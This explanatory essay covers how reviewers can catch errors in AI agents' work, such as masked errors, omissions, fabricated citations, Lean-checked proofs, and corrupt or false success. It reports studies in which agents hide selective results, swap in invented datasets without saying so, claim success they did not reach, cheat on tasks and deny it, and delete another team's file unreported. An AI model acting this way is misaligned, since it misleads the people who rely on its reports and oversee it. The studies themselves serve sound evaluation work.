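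An error can be masked in a market report's recommendation and still appear elsewhere in the report. Suppose the analysis agent would recommend the warehouse at any average price between €4,000 and €5,000. If the real and misread prices are both in that range, the error doesn't change the recommendation, but the price on page 6 is still wrong, and it looks normal. Next year, with lower demand, a similar misreading could reverse the recommendation.

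Masking is possible because a step can turn different inputs into the same output, which Clark and Hierons call a collision. They measure how much information a step destroys in this way and call it *squeeziness*:

squeeziness = H(input) − H(output)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a quantity with possible values *x* and probabilities *p*(*x*), it is −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*). For example, eight equally likely values have an entropy of 3 bits. A step that gives a different output for every input has a squeeziness of zero, so it cannot mask an error in its input.

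Suppose instead that a step sorts six equally likely inputs into two groups. Splitting them three and three destroys 1.58 bits of information, while splitting them one and five destroys 1.93 bits. The chance that two different inputs end up in the same group is 40% with the even split and 67% with the uneven one. An older measure, the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs, is 3 for both splits.

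In simulations with random groupings, Clark and Hierons found correlations above 0.96 between squeeziness and the chance of a collision, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 for the older measure. Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019), in *Normalised squeeziness and failed error propagation*, later showed that squeeziness is unsuitable for comparing programs with different sets of possible inputs, and proposed a normalised version. Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) found that this version, calculated for a whole program, correlated strongly with how often errors failed to reach the output.

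Software testers call it *failed error propagation* when a fault changes a program's internal state but not its output. Androutsopoulos, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the relationship between conditional entropy and failed error propagation*, ran more than 7 million test cases on 30 programs and found that it affected about one test in ten on average. Two of their entropy measures had rank correlations of nearly 0.95 with failed error propagation. The rate varies a lot between programs. Ibias, Hierons and Núñez cite an earlier study in which it affected at least 60% of the tests in 13% of the programs.

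Whether an error still shows in the final result also seems to depend on how much of a program runs before anyone checks it. Jahangirova and colleagues studied real faults in Java programs. When they tested individual methods, which are small units of code, no errors disappeared before reaching the output in 258,372 runs. When they ran a whole program that rewrites JavaScript files, errors disappeared in 60 of 528 runs, or 11.4%. That percentage is uncertain because only 22 faults were involved and one accounted for 41 of the 60 cases. But a longer run gives an error more chances to disappear, and they recommend checking intermediate results when testing whole systems.

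Squeeziness is difficult to apply directly to agents because the entropy of a twelve-page report is hard to calculate. The same reasoning can still help identify which handoffs deserve attention. A step that reduces a long analysis to "open the warehouse" can hide far more errors than one that reformats a table.

A run can also end in the right result despite a process error that no later step cancelled. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this corrupt success. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs that had received a perfect score for their outcome, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule, so a perfect outcome was poor evidence of a correct procedure. These 48 runs were not necessarily dangerous, because some of the rules were minor, such as a ban on writing to the user and calling a tool in the same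 message.

### Four classes of error

A reviewer can catch the wrong total from the market report alone, but needs an outside source to catch the invented survey and the wrong price. A manager who checks recent government announcements can also find the missing subsidy notice, although nothing in the report gives a reason to look.

No outside source lists the nineteen forecasts that the analysis agent left out. They are in the trace, if the company kept it. Otherwise, someone has to redo the forecast with other starting years and price assumptions to see that most versions come out far below 14%. Rerunning the pipeline might not be enough, because the analysis agent could again try twenty versions and report the most optimistic one.

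An error can move from one class to another. If the manager cannot get the yearbook, the only way to check the price may be the copy of the row that the extraction agent saved in the trace.

| Class of error | What the reviewer needs | Errors in the market report |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the artifact alone | The finished report and time to check it | Total of 105,000 |
| Visible with outside sources | The association's publications, the yearbook, government announcements | Invented survey; price of €4,900; missing subsidy notice |
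| Visible only with the trace | The record of all twenty forecasts | Growth of 14%, if the company kept the trace |
| Visible only by rerunning the work | New forecasts with other starting years and price assumptions | Growth of 14%, if the company did not keep the trace |

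## Errors that can still be found in the finished work

The manager reviewing the market report has half an hour and a web browser. Some of the five errors can be found in a minute and others take most of the half hour, so it helps to know how long each check takes, what it requires besides the report, and what it misses.

### Sums, contradictions and odd values

If the rows of a sales table add up to 95,000 but the table gives a total of 105,000, a reviewer can catch the error with a calculator. Reviewers can also check the report against itself to find a wrong growth rate, a chart that disagrees with the paragraph beside it, or a recommendation in the summary that contradicts the body. A program can redo the arithmetic in seconds, but finding contradictions in the text takes longer because someone has to read the whole report carefully.

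When figures don't add up to the stated total, a reviewer can't tell which number is wrong without checking the spreadsheet. The writing agent may have added incorrectly, or it may have typed 41,000 where the spreadsheet had 51,000. Correct arithmetic is also only weak evidence that the figures themselves are right. The analysis agent could correctly calculate a price rise of 8.9% from the misread €4,900.

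A reader who knows roughly what a value should be can sometimes see that it is off. An experienced manager can do this with little effort, while a newcomer needs something to compare with, such as last year's report. Anyone would notice an average price of €49,000 for a cargo bike, but €4,900 is an ordinary price. If the correct average is €4,300, calculating the size of the market can help a little, because the error raises the total for 95,000 bikes from €409 million to €466 million. A manager who has seen a reliable figure near €400 million might ask why the report's is higher, but many estimates of a market's size are off by more than that.

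Reviewers who judge figures by plausibility also raise false alarms. They may mistake a halving of sales within a year for a typing error when the end of a subsidy could have caused it.

### An invented case and a real one with an invented quotation

To find out that the survey on page 5 is made up, the manager has to look for it outside the report. Lawyers have had to learn to check AI-written citations this way. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, C.D. Cal. (2025), an insurance dispute in federal court in California, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to a second firm without mentioning the AI. Lawyers there worked the outline's citations into a ten-page brief, and apparently nobody at either firm checked them. The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to deal with a disagreement over confidential documents.

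Wilner found the cited decisions persuasive, or at least intriguing, and opened the legal database Westlaw to read several of them. He could not find one, *Booth v. Allstate*, by its citation or by the parties' names. Another, *National Steel Products*, was a real decision but did not contain the long passage that the brief quoted from it. Wilner emailed the lawyers about both. They said they had included the two faulty references inadvertently. The new version they filed about two hours later left both out but still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

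Wilner then ordered the lawyers to check every citation and quotation. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. They included a second nonexistent case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, which Wilner had not asked about. At least three real decisions came with quotations that do not appear in them, and some other references gave the wrong page.

A reviewer with access to the right catalogue can expose an invented source within a minute or two by looking it up. An empty search isn't quite proof, because catalogues have gaps and citations have typing errors, but the reviewer can then ask the author for a copy. An invented quotation from a real decision passes this check, so the reviewer has to open the decision and search for the quoted words. A paraphrase can't be searched for in this way, so the reviewer has to read the relevant part of the source and decide whether it supports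 the claim. The reviewer would have to read the yearbook this way to find that the price of €4,900 came from the wrong row.

In the *Lacey* case, a reader who knew the law had little reason to be suspicious. Wilner remarked that the invented material was fairly close to the actual law, and the lawyers' own corrections describe several of the false quotations as correct statements of the law.

Checking all 27 citations would have taken four and a half hours at ten minutes each. Instead, the two firms had to pay $31,100, about $26,100 of it for the time Wilner spent on the matter. Wilner also refused to consider the brief.

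A reviewer with less time could check a random sample, such as five of the 27 citations. Looking up those five gives a 34% chance of finding at least one of the two nonexistent cases. Reading the cited pages as well gives an 89% chance of finding at least one of the nine errors, if reading reveals all of them. But a sample mainly shows whether there is a problem. The lawyers treated Wilner's two examples as a complete list, when two bad citations were a good reason to check the other 25.

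### Running code and rereading the request

If the finished work is a program, the reviewer can run it. This requires realistic inputs, correct results to compare the output with, and a computer set up like the one where people will use the program. It also requires some caution, since unfamiliar code can delete files.

Tests that an agent wrote along with the code are weaker evidence, because they can contain the same misunderstanding. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a function that looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong. The tests passed because their author had arranged the test files according to the same wrong assumption. In real use, the component ran without the file for five days, and nobody read the log message about it.

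Code can also run without errors and do something nobody asked for. To catch this, the reviewer should compare the result with the original request point by point. If the manager asked about a warehouse and got a report on opening shops, the reviewer will see the mistake at a glance. Mistakes are harder to find when the request left something out. Suppose the manager wanted the warehouse in time for the spring season but didn't say so in the request. A colleague who had only the text of the request would accept a plan for an autumn opening that the manager would reject.

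The costs in this table are rough estimates for work about the size of the market report.

| Check | Needed besides the finished work | Cost | Errors that get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo sums and compare statements | Nothing | Minutes | Wrong figures used consistently |
| Judge whether values are plausible | Knowledge of the field, or an earlier report | Seconds per value | Errors of ordinary size |
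| Look up each source | A catalogue or database | A minute or two per source | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| Read the cited passage | The source itself | Ten minutes or more per source | Mistakes in the source |
| Run the code | A suitable computer, inputs and correct results | Minutes to hours | Situations that nobody tries |
| Compare with the request | The request and its purpose | Minutes | Mistakes in the request itself |

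### Failures that a reader noticed and the tests did not

Wu's study also offers some evidence on how much ordinary reading can add to automated tests. It examines a personal assistant that one person runs on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs gather material, write digests and send them to the user's messaging apps. The code has 4,286 unit tests, which test individual pieces of the code, and 827 further checks.

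Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which something went wrong but no automatic indicator showed it. A person eventually noticed roughly 70% of them by reading the output as a user would. Some signs were simple, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that never arrived.

In one failure, a nightly job was using a language model to summarise about 290 notes. A malformed character in some text from the web cut a request short, so the job got back an error page. A logging mistake then sent the error messages to the place where the job stored its summaries. A model in the next step was instructed to find connections between the summaries, but it found error codes instead and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". There was no crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine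 digest, and all the tests passed.

A digest's analysis of a crisis could be internally consistent, so the useful check would have been to search for news of the crisis. Another digest announced that the user's own project had released a new version, although the version number existed only in the project's internal notes. The reader already had the outside knowledge needed to catch that error. In a third case, a weekly review filled with leftover headings looked plausible enough that casual reading missed the problem for weeks.

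To catch more of these failures, Wu set aside 30 minutes a week for reading the output, with no programming allowed. Wu also had a language model criticise each day's output. The model found real errors, including a fabrication, but it once flagged a passage as missing when it was there.

The 70% does not show that reading is better than testing, because Wu counted only failures that the tests had missed, and the tests may have stopped many other errors before anyone could see them. The count also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet, such as a false story that the user believed. The system's operator and the AI model Claude, which had helped to build the system, classified the failures without an independent judge, and Wu acknowledges that this operator may be unusually attentive. The operator also saw output from the same jobs every day and could tell when it changed, whereas the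 cargo-bike manager gets one report a quarter.

Finding errors by reading was also slow, and the failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. But once a person finds an error, they can often add an automatic check to catch it next time. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and judged that the existing automatic checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of them from happening again.

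### Proofs that a computer can check

A reviewer can verify a formal proof in mathematics without any record of how it was produced. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking, and Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. If an agent tries twenty proofs and the first nineteen fail, the twentieth is as valid as if it had been the first, whereas the same kind of selection ruined the growth forecast in the market report.

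On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Experts review what goes into Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

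Certification required checking that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, the code compiled, the theorem proved was exactly that statement, and the proof was valid. Programs did almost all of this checking. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Two independent tools compared its theorem with the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors and in other programming languages, accepted it. Using several checkers matters because any one of them can be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions that Lean itself has had a bug that affected its ability to reject false proofs (its soundness).

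The checks relied more on machines than on people. A log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), kept on the day of the release, shows that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors and that one independent checker needed less than 28 minutes for the full proof. But the machines have to be large. Buzzard ran out of memory while compiling another AI-written proof, Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

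People still had to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This was unusually easy because the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it 16 months before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make it easier to prove.

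### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A specification describes what someone is supposed to prove or build. If it is wrong, a perfect check of the proof won't help. Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3, but the Lean version also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because Lean only checks that the statement is meaningful. Someone trying to prove it would discover the mistake, though, because a false statement can't be proved.

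A statement that is wrong but provable is more dangerous. It may be weaker than the intended one. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard discusses 290 of their results that come with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem open since 1960, the code's headline theorem is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

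*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes an error found while translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The reference work lists the points where a certain function is zero, in order of their distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed a complete list ordered by a different coordinate, and no such list exists. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so Lean accepted a proof that established nothing about the function.

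All the AI judges that Mei and Douglas tried had accepted this statement as a faithful translation. A mechanical test caught the error by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. The proof still compiled, which it shouldn't have if it depended on the original conclusion.

Mei and Douglas combined that test with two others. In one, a program tries out a formula with numbers. In the other, one model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the programmer's comments, and a second model compares the translation with the original. On a collection of undergraduate problems, 14.8% of the statements that GPT-5.5 accepted on its own were wrong according to the collection's labels, compared with 9.2% of those accepted by the combined method. On a collection that Mei and Douglas assembled from their own project, the share fell from 15.7% to 4.8%.

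The stricter method also flagged more statements that were labelled correct. The share of these statements it flagged rose from 8.0% to 14.7% on the undergraduate problems and from 17.6% to 45.1% on the paper's own collection. Some of these flags are still useful to an expert, because the labels can be wrong. In a third collection, of graduate-level problems, experts found real defects in 61 flagged statements that had been labelled correct, compared with 35 false alarms.

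Even reading a theorem's statement can be a large job. Buzzard estimates that the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem with an AI-written proof, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the groups involved.

### Where the ideas came from

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the equations for the motion of fluids can produce infinite speeds. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. Hales lists the result among the theorems that now have a formal proof.

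The argument since then has been about *provenance*, the record of where something came from and what was done to it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI heard about their progress and then adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledges that its proof uses a similar method but denies that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work influenced it. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the method.

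Buckmaster and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In a passage quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but Buckmaster says it did not answer the question about training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It adds that there is no evidence that their private work trained the model that found the proof. OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). Those two months include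 the pair's breakthrough on 15 August, but not most of their year of drafts.

Lean cannot show whether an idea was borrowed or original, because both can lead to the same valid proof. A complete trace of the 88 hours could show what instructions the agents received and which documents they opened, but not whether the model had learned the approach in training. Only OpenAI's records of its training data could help establish that.

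## Omissions, hidden selection and skipped steps

A manager who checks every sentence of the market report against a reliable source will find the wrong total, the invented survey and the wrong price. But this check won't reveal the subsidy that is ending or the nineteen other forecasts, because no sentence in the report mentions them.

### Checking in two directions

Financial auditors check a sales ledger in two directions. In vouching, they pick entries from the ledger and look for a delivery note behind each one. This can expose an invented sale but never an unrecorded one, however many entries they check. In tracing, they pick delivery notes and look for each one in the ledger, which can expose an unrecorded sale but not an invented one.

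Looking up the survey and opening the yearbook are both vouching, which tests whether the report's claims have support. To test whether anything is missing, the manager has to start from the sources, and the choice of sources determines which omissions the manager can find. The search agent's saved files might include a caveat that the writing agent dropped, such as a note that a sales figure covers only some dealers. If the company kept the trace, the manager could also check the search results that the search agent rejected. But the search agent never retrieved the subsidy notice, so the manager will find it only by starting outside the pipeline, for instance from each government's recent transport announcements.

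Most of those announcements don't belong in the report. A twelve-page report has to leave out nearly everything published about cargo bikes, and an omission matters only if it could change the decision. With half an hour, the manager could list five or six things that would make the warehouse a bad idea, such as a new competitor, a change in road rules or the end of a subsidy, and then look for each in the report. It is probably better to write the list before reading, because the headings of a well-organised report look like a complete list of topics. This method misses anything the manager doesn't think of. Lawyers also need to find documents they can't anticipate, so they sample the ones their search discarded.

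### Twenty tests and one finding

Researchers call a result significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5% of the time. Suppose an agent tests twenty things that have no effect on bike sales, such as the colour of a dealer's sign. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false "finding" is

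1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. Five tests already give a 23% chance, and fourteen give slightly more than an even one.

If an agent runs twenty tests and writes up only the one that worked, the reader gets a question, a method, a correct calculation and a significant result, just as they would from an honest paper about a single test. A reader who knew about the other nineteen could easily correct for them by requiring each of the twenty tests to be significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false finding just under 5%. But the number of tests is recorded only in the trace. A reader who doesn't know it can still have someone repeat the reported test on new data, where an effect that doesn't exist has only a 5% chance of producing a significant result.

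The 64% does not apply to the 14% growth forecast, because the forecast was not a significance test and its twenty versions all used the same sales figures. But reporting only the highest version misleads in the same way. An honest report would have included all twenty results, and the manager would have read the recommendation quite differently.

### Four faults in two AI research systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan a machine-learning study, run the experiments and write the paper. They looked for four faults: hidden selection, choosing easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, and reporting whichever measure of success looks best. They invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured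 shapes, so that the systems could not draw on results they had seen in training.

To test how the systems choose datasets, the researchers offered them twenty, in random order and under meaningless names, and asked them to pick four. Each dataset came with a supposed record score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1% of the time, and 18.0% of the time when the researchers removed the record scores.

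For the leakage test, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong answer without telling the systems, so the best honest score was about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the datasets they were given with smaller or invented ones. The AI Scientist v2 did this in four of its twenty runs and reported scores between 97% and 100%, and its papers sometimes did not mention the change. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run and invented a dataset in another. The reason recorded in its log for inventing the data was faster training or prototyping. The papers from those two runs did not disclose the changes.

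Agent Laboratory's run with invented data scored only 66%. A perfect score might make a reader suspicious, but even a reader who knew about the 70% ceiling would have had no reason to look further at this one.

Both systems chose measures arbitrarily, but the study found no sign that these choices systematically inflated the results. The researchers had defined two equally good measures and arranged the test data so that one would give a lower score. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all twenty runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both measures with its own.

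Hidden selection can occur because both systems run several experiments and use a scoring step to decide which to pursue or report. Test data are supposed to show how well a finished program handles new cases, so a system that picks its winner by test score will overstate how good the winner is. Luo and colleagues took twenty research projects with five candidate experiments each, ranked from best to worst on every score. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and let each system choose again. They ran 200 trials in each condition.

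| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the test scores reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate in almost half of the trials. Reversing the scores would have changed nothing if the systems had ignored them, so the table shows that test scores influence the choice. A reader of the finished paper sees only the chosen experiment. Real experiments rarely produce such contradictory scores, so we cannot use the table to estimate how much either system exaggerates in a typical paper.

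### An auditor with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the four faults, using an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than a person. For each fault, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. Each cell below gives the result from the paper alone, then the result with all three.

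| Fault | Correct verdicts | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Hidden selection | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

With only the paper, this auditor did little better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. It flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44.3% of the sound ones. The logs and code helped most with leaked data, which an auditor can see in the lines of code that split the dataset. With them, the auditor also caught twice as many cases of hidden selection but raised no fewer false alarms. That may be because honest research also involves many trial runs, and an auditor can't tell from the log which ones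 the paper should have mentioned.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Leaked data and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them in existing projects. To plant a leak, they changed the code and adjusted the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, a reader could only have guessed from it whether there was a leak, and the auditor's 45.5% is weak evidence of its skill. Planted faults may also be easier to find in a log than natural ones. A stronger model, or a person who knows the field, might learn more from a paper based on an unsuitable dataset.

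Even with the logs, this auditor would be hard to use alone. If one paper in ten had a given fault and the auditor performed at its overall rates, fewer than a quarter of the papers it flagged would have the fault (0.078 out of 0.348). If it saw only the paper, the share would be about one in ten, the same as for papers picked at random. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated papers, which would at least give reviewers a way to check what the auditor flags.

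### A correct refund without the required check

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives a simple example of a skipped step. A support agent has to confirm that an order qualifies for a refund before paying. In one run it checks, and in another it pays without checking. Because the order did qualify, the customer gets the same amount and the same message both times.

Mohammadi gave a small AI model only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and asked it to flag runs in which something had gone wrong. The model did not detect any of the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but in all 151 pairs it gave the same verdict on the faulty run and the correct run it came from. It was flagging certain types of request, whether or not the run was faulty.

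When given the full record and told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. But it did badly on the reply itself, where some faulty runs had added an invented promise. The model always caught one of the four promises used, but it caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. Checking the steps therefore cannot replace reading the result. The support desk was also a small scripted environment with a six-step procedure, and real traces are much messier.

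Automatic tests of agents often miss the same kind of failure as the judge that read only replies. For this reason, *CXBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in regulated industries, scores outcome and process separately. Its outcome check passes a correctly filed bank dispute even if the agent didn't give the customer the required disclosures.

### Analyses that should have stopped

Some steps determine whether the next one should happen. Suppose a factory wants to know why its parts vary in thickness. Before analysing the variation, an engineer measures the same parts several times to test the gauge. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, or cannot distinguish at least five groups of sizes, the engineer has to stop or find another method, because any later analysis would partly reflect errors in the gauge.

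*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks built around rules of this kind. At 40 decision points, the researchers prepared some data that passed the check and some that failed it. Agents chose correctly 92% of the time when the data passed and 19% of the time when it failed. Overlooking failed checks was not the main problem. In 174 of the 548 wrong decisions after a failed check, the agent had correctly calculated and recorded the failing value before it ran the barred analysis.

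This scoring is strict because it counts any barred calculation as an error, even if the agent never uses it. So the researchers asked certified quality experts to read a sample of the reports without knowing how the scoring program had judged them. The sample included 32 cases in which an agent had taken the wrong route after a failed check. In 17 of them, the report asserted a barred conclusion or recommended an action that the failed check ruled out. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or used a substitute that the experts accepted. After weighting the whole sample to represent all decisions where a check had failed, the researchers estimate that reports act on invalid evidence in 47% of them (interval 31% to 61%).

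Of those 15 reports, the ones in which the agent used an acceptable substitute are probably harmless, because the conclusion rests on a valid method and the barred calculation only wasted some computing time. A report that leaves out the invalid figure without explanation is more doubtful. If it also fails to mention that the gauge is unreliable, the factory will go on measuring with it, and that omission may matter more than the figure would have. The published counts do not include how many of the 15 reports mentioned the failed check.

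The invalid figure may also remain in a working file, where the next agent in a pipeline could use it with no warning that it is invalid. Someone deciding whether to use the same agent again should count all 32 cases, since the agents made the same mistake in each, although it reached the conclusions in about half.

Telling the agents that they could stop, and that stopping would count as finishing the task, helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra decided correctly after a failed check 79% of the time, up from 23%, but its accuracy after a passed check fell from 82% to 67%. The other twelve models still decided correctly less than 50% of the time after a failed check.

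### Corrupt success and false success

Corrupt success means that an agent reached the right outcome by breaking the procedure. Its counterpart is false success, where an agent claims an outcome it never reached.

*Beyond Task Completion* measured how often agents in airline and retail customer service completed a task but broke at least one of six requirements, which it calls corrupt success. Between 27% and 78% of successful runs were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Mistral-Large-3 the highest. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in more runs than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but in fewer when corrupt successes were excluded (16% against 27%).

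GPT-5 also served as the judge in that study. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly sampled judgements, and about 95% of the 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes. They did not check the other successful runs in the same way, so the judge may have missed some corrupt successes. The six requirements also cover more than skipped steps. An agent failed if it misstated a policy or left a question unanswered, which a customer could sometimes notice from the conversation.

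*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) avoids the problem of an unreliable judge by writing the rules into a simulation. Its agents help patients get care, for instance by finding out who pays for a walking frame and ordering it. As each action happens, the simulation checks whether the patient has given permission, whether the agent has evidence for what it says, and whether a rule forbids the action. Of the 921 runs that achieved everything required, 254 (28%) broke a rule. The agent lacked a permission it needed in 164 of these, acted or wrote without evidence in 126, and did something forbidden in 88. Some runs fell into more than one group.

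Claude Opus 5 achieved the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in 52.5% of runs. Someone who compared only the outcomes would have judged Claude clearly better.

False success is easier to expose because the reviewer can check the actual outcome instead of the trace. If an agent reports that it has cancelled a flight, the booking system shows whether it has. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared such claims with the final database state in 9,876 customer-service runs. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those.

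| Type of task | Share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success | How Advani identified the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail service | 45–48% | Word patterns in the last message |
| Telecom service | 3% | Word patterns in the last message |
| Everyday apps such as email and shopping | 75.8% | A status that the agent itself recorded |

These figures are shares of failures, but across all customer-service runs, about 6% ended in a false success. People who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the word-pattern results 91.5% of the time. The figure for everyday apps comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and leaves out agents that always record success or record nothing.

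In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked, which may explain the low rate there. But Advani had only one set of tasks of this kind and does not claim that the customer's check caused the low rate.

AI judges that read the customer-service runs were poor at spotting false success, apparently because they took a confident closing message as a sign that the work was done. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5, while a simple program based on word frequencies reached 0.83. When each could flag 10% of the runs for human review, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, although half of the program's flags were false alarms. A person who reads only the closing message might make the same mistake, but can check the result in the booking system in a minute.

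### Write-ups that claim too much

Research reports are harder to check than flight bookings, because no database records the right answer. Epoch AI, a research group, dealt with this by comparing agents' work with a known human result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups, hence the article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch AI could measure the exaggeration because it already knew what a good method would achieve, but someone reading a write-up about a new question has no such figure to compare it with.

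Asking the agent isn't a reliable check either. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that examine medical records, gives credit for a method described in a report only if the trace confirms that the agent used it.

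How much a reviewer should worry depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A reviewer who checked only the free space would have missed this.

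If cheating leaves no trace in the result, reading the result can't help a reviewer judge whether it happened. A reviewer who put the chance of cheating at under 1% for one model and over 60% for another would have the same estimates after reading. These rates come from one company's scenarios and won't carry over exactly to market reports. Still, the manager may learn more about hidden faults from knowing which model did the work than from another careful reading of the twelve pages.

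### Does the process matter if the result is right?

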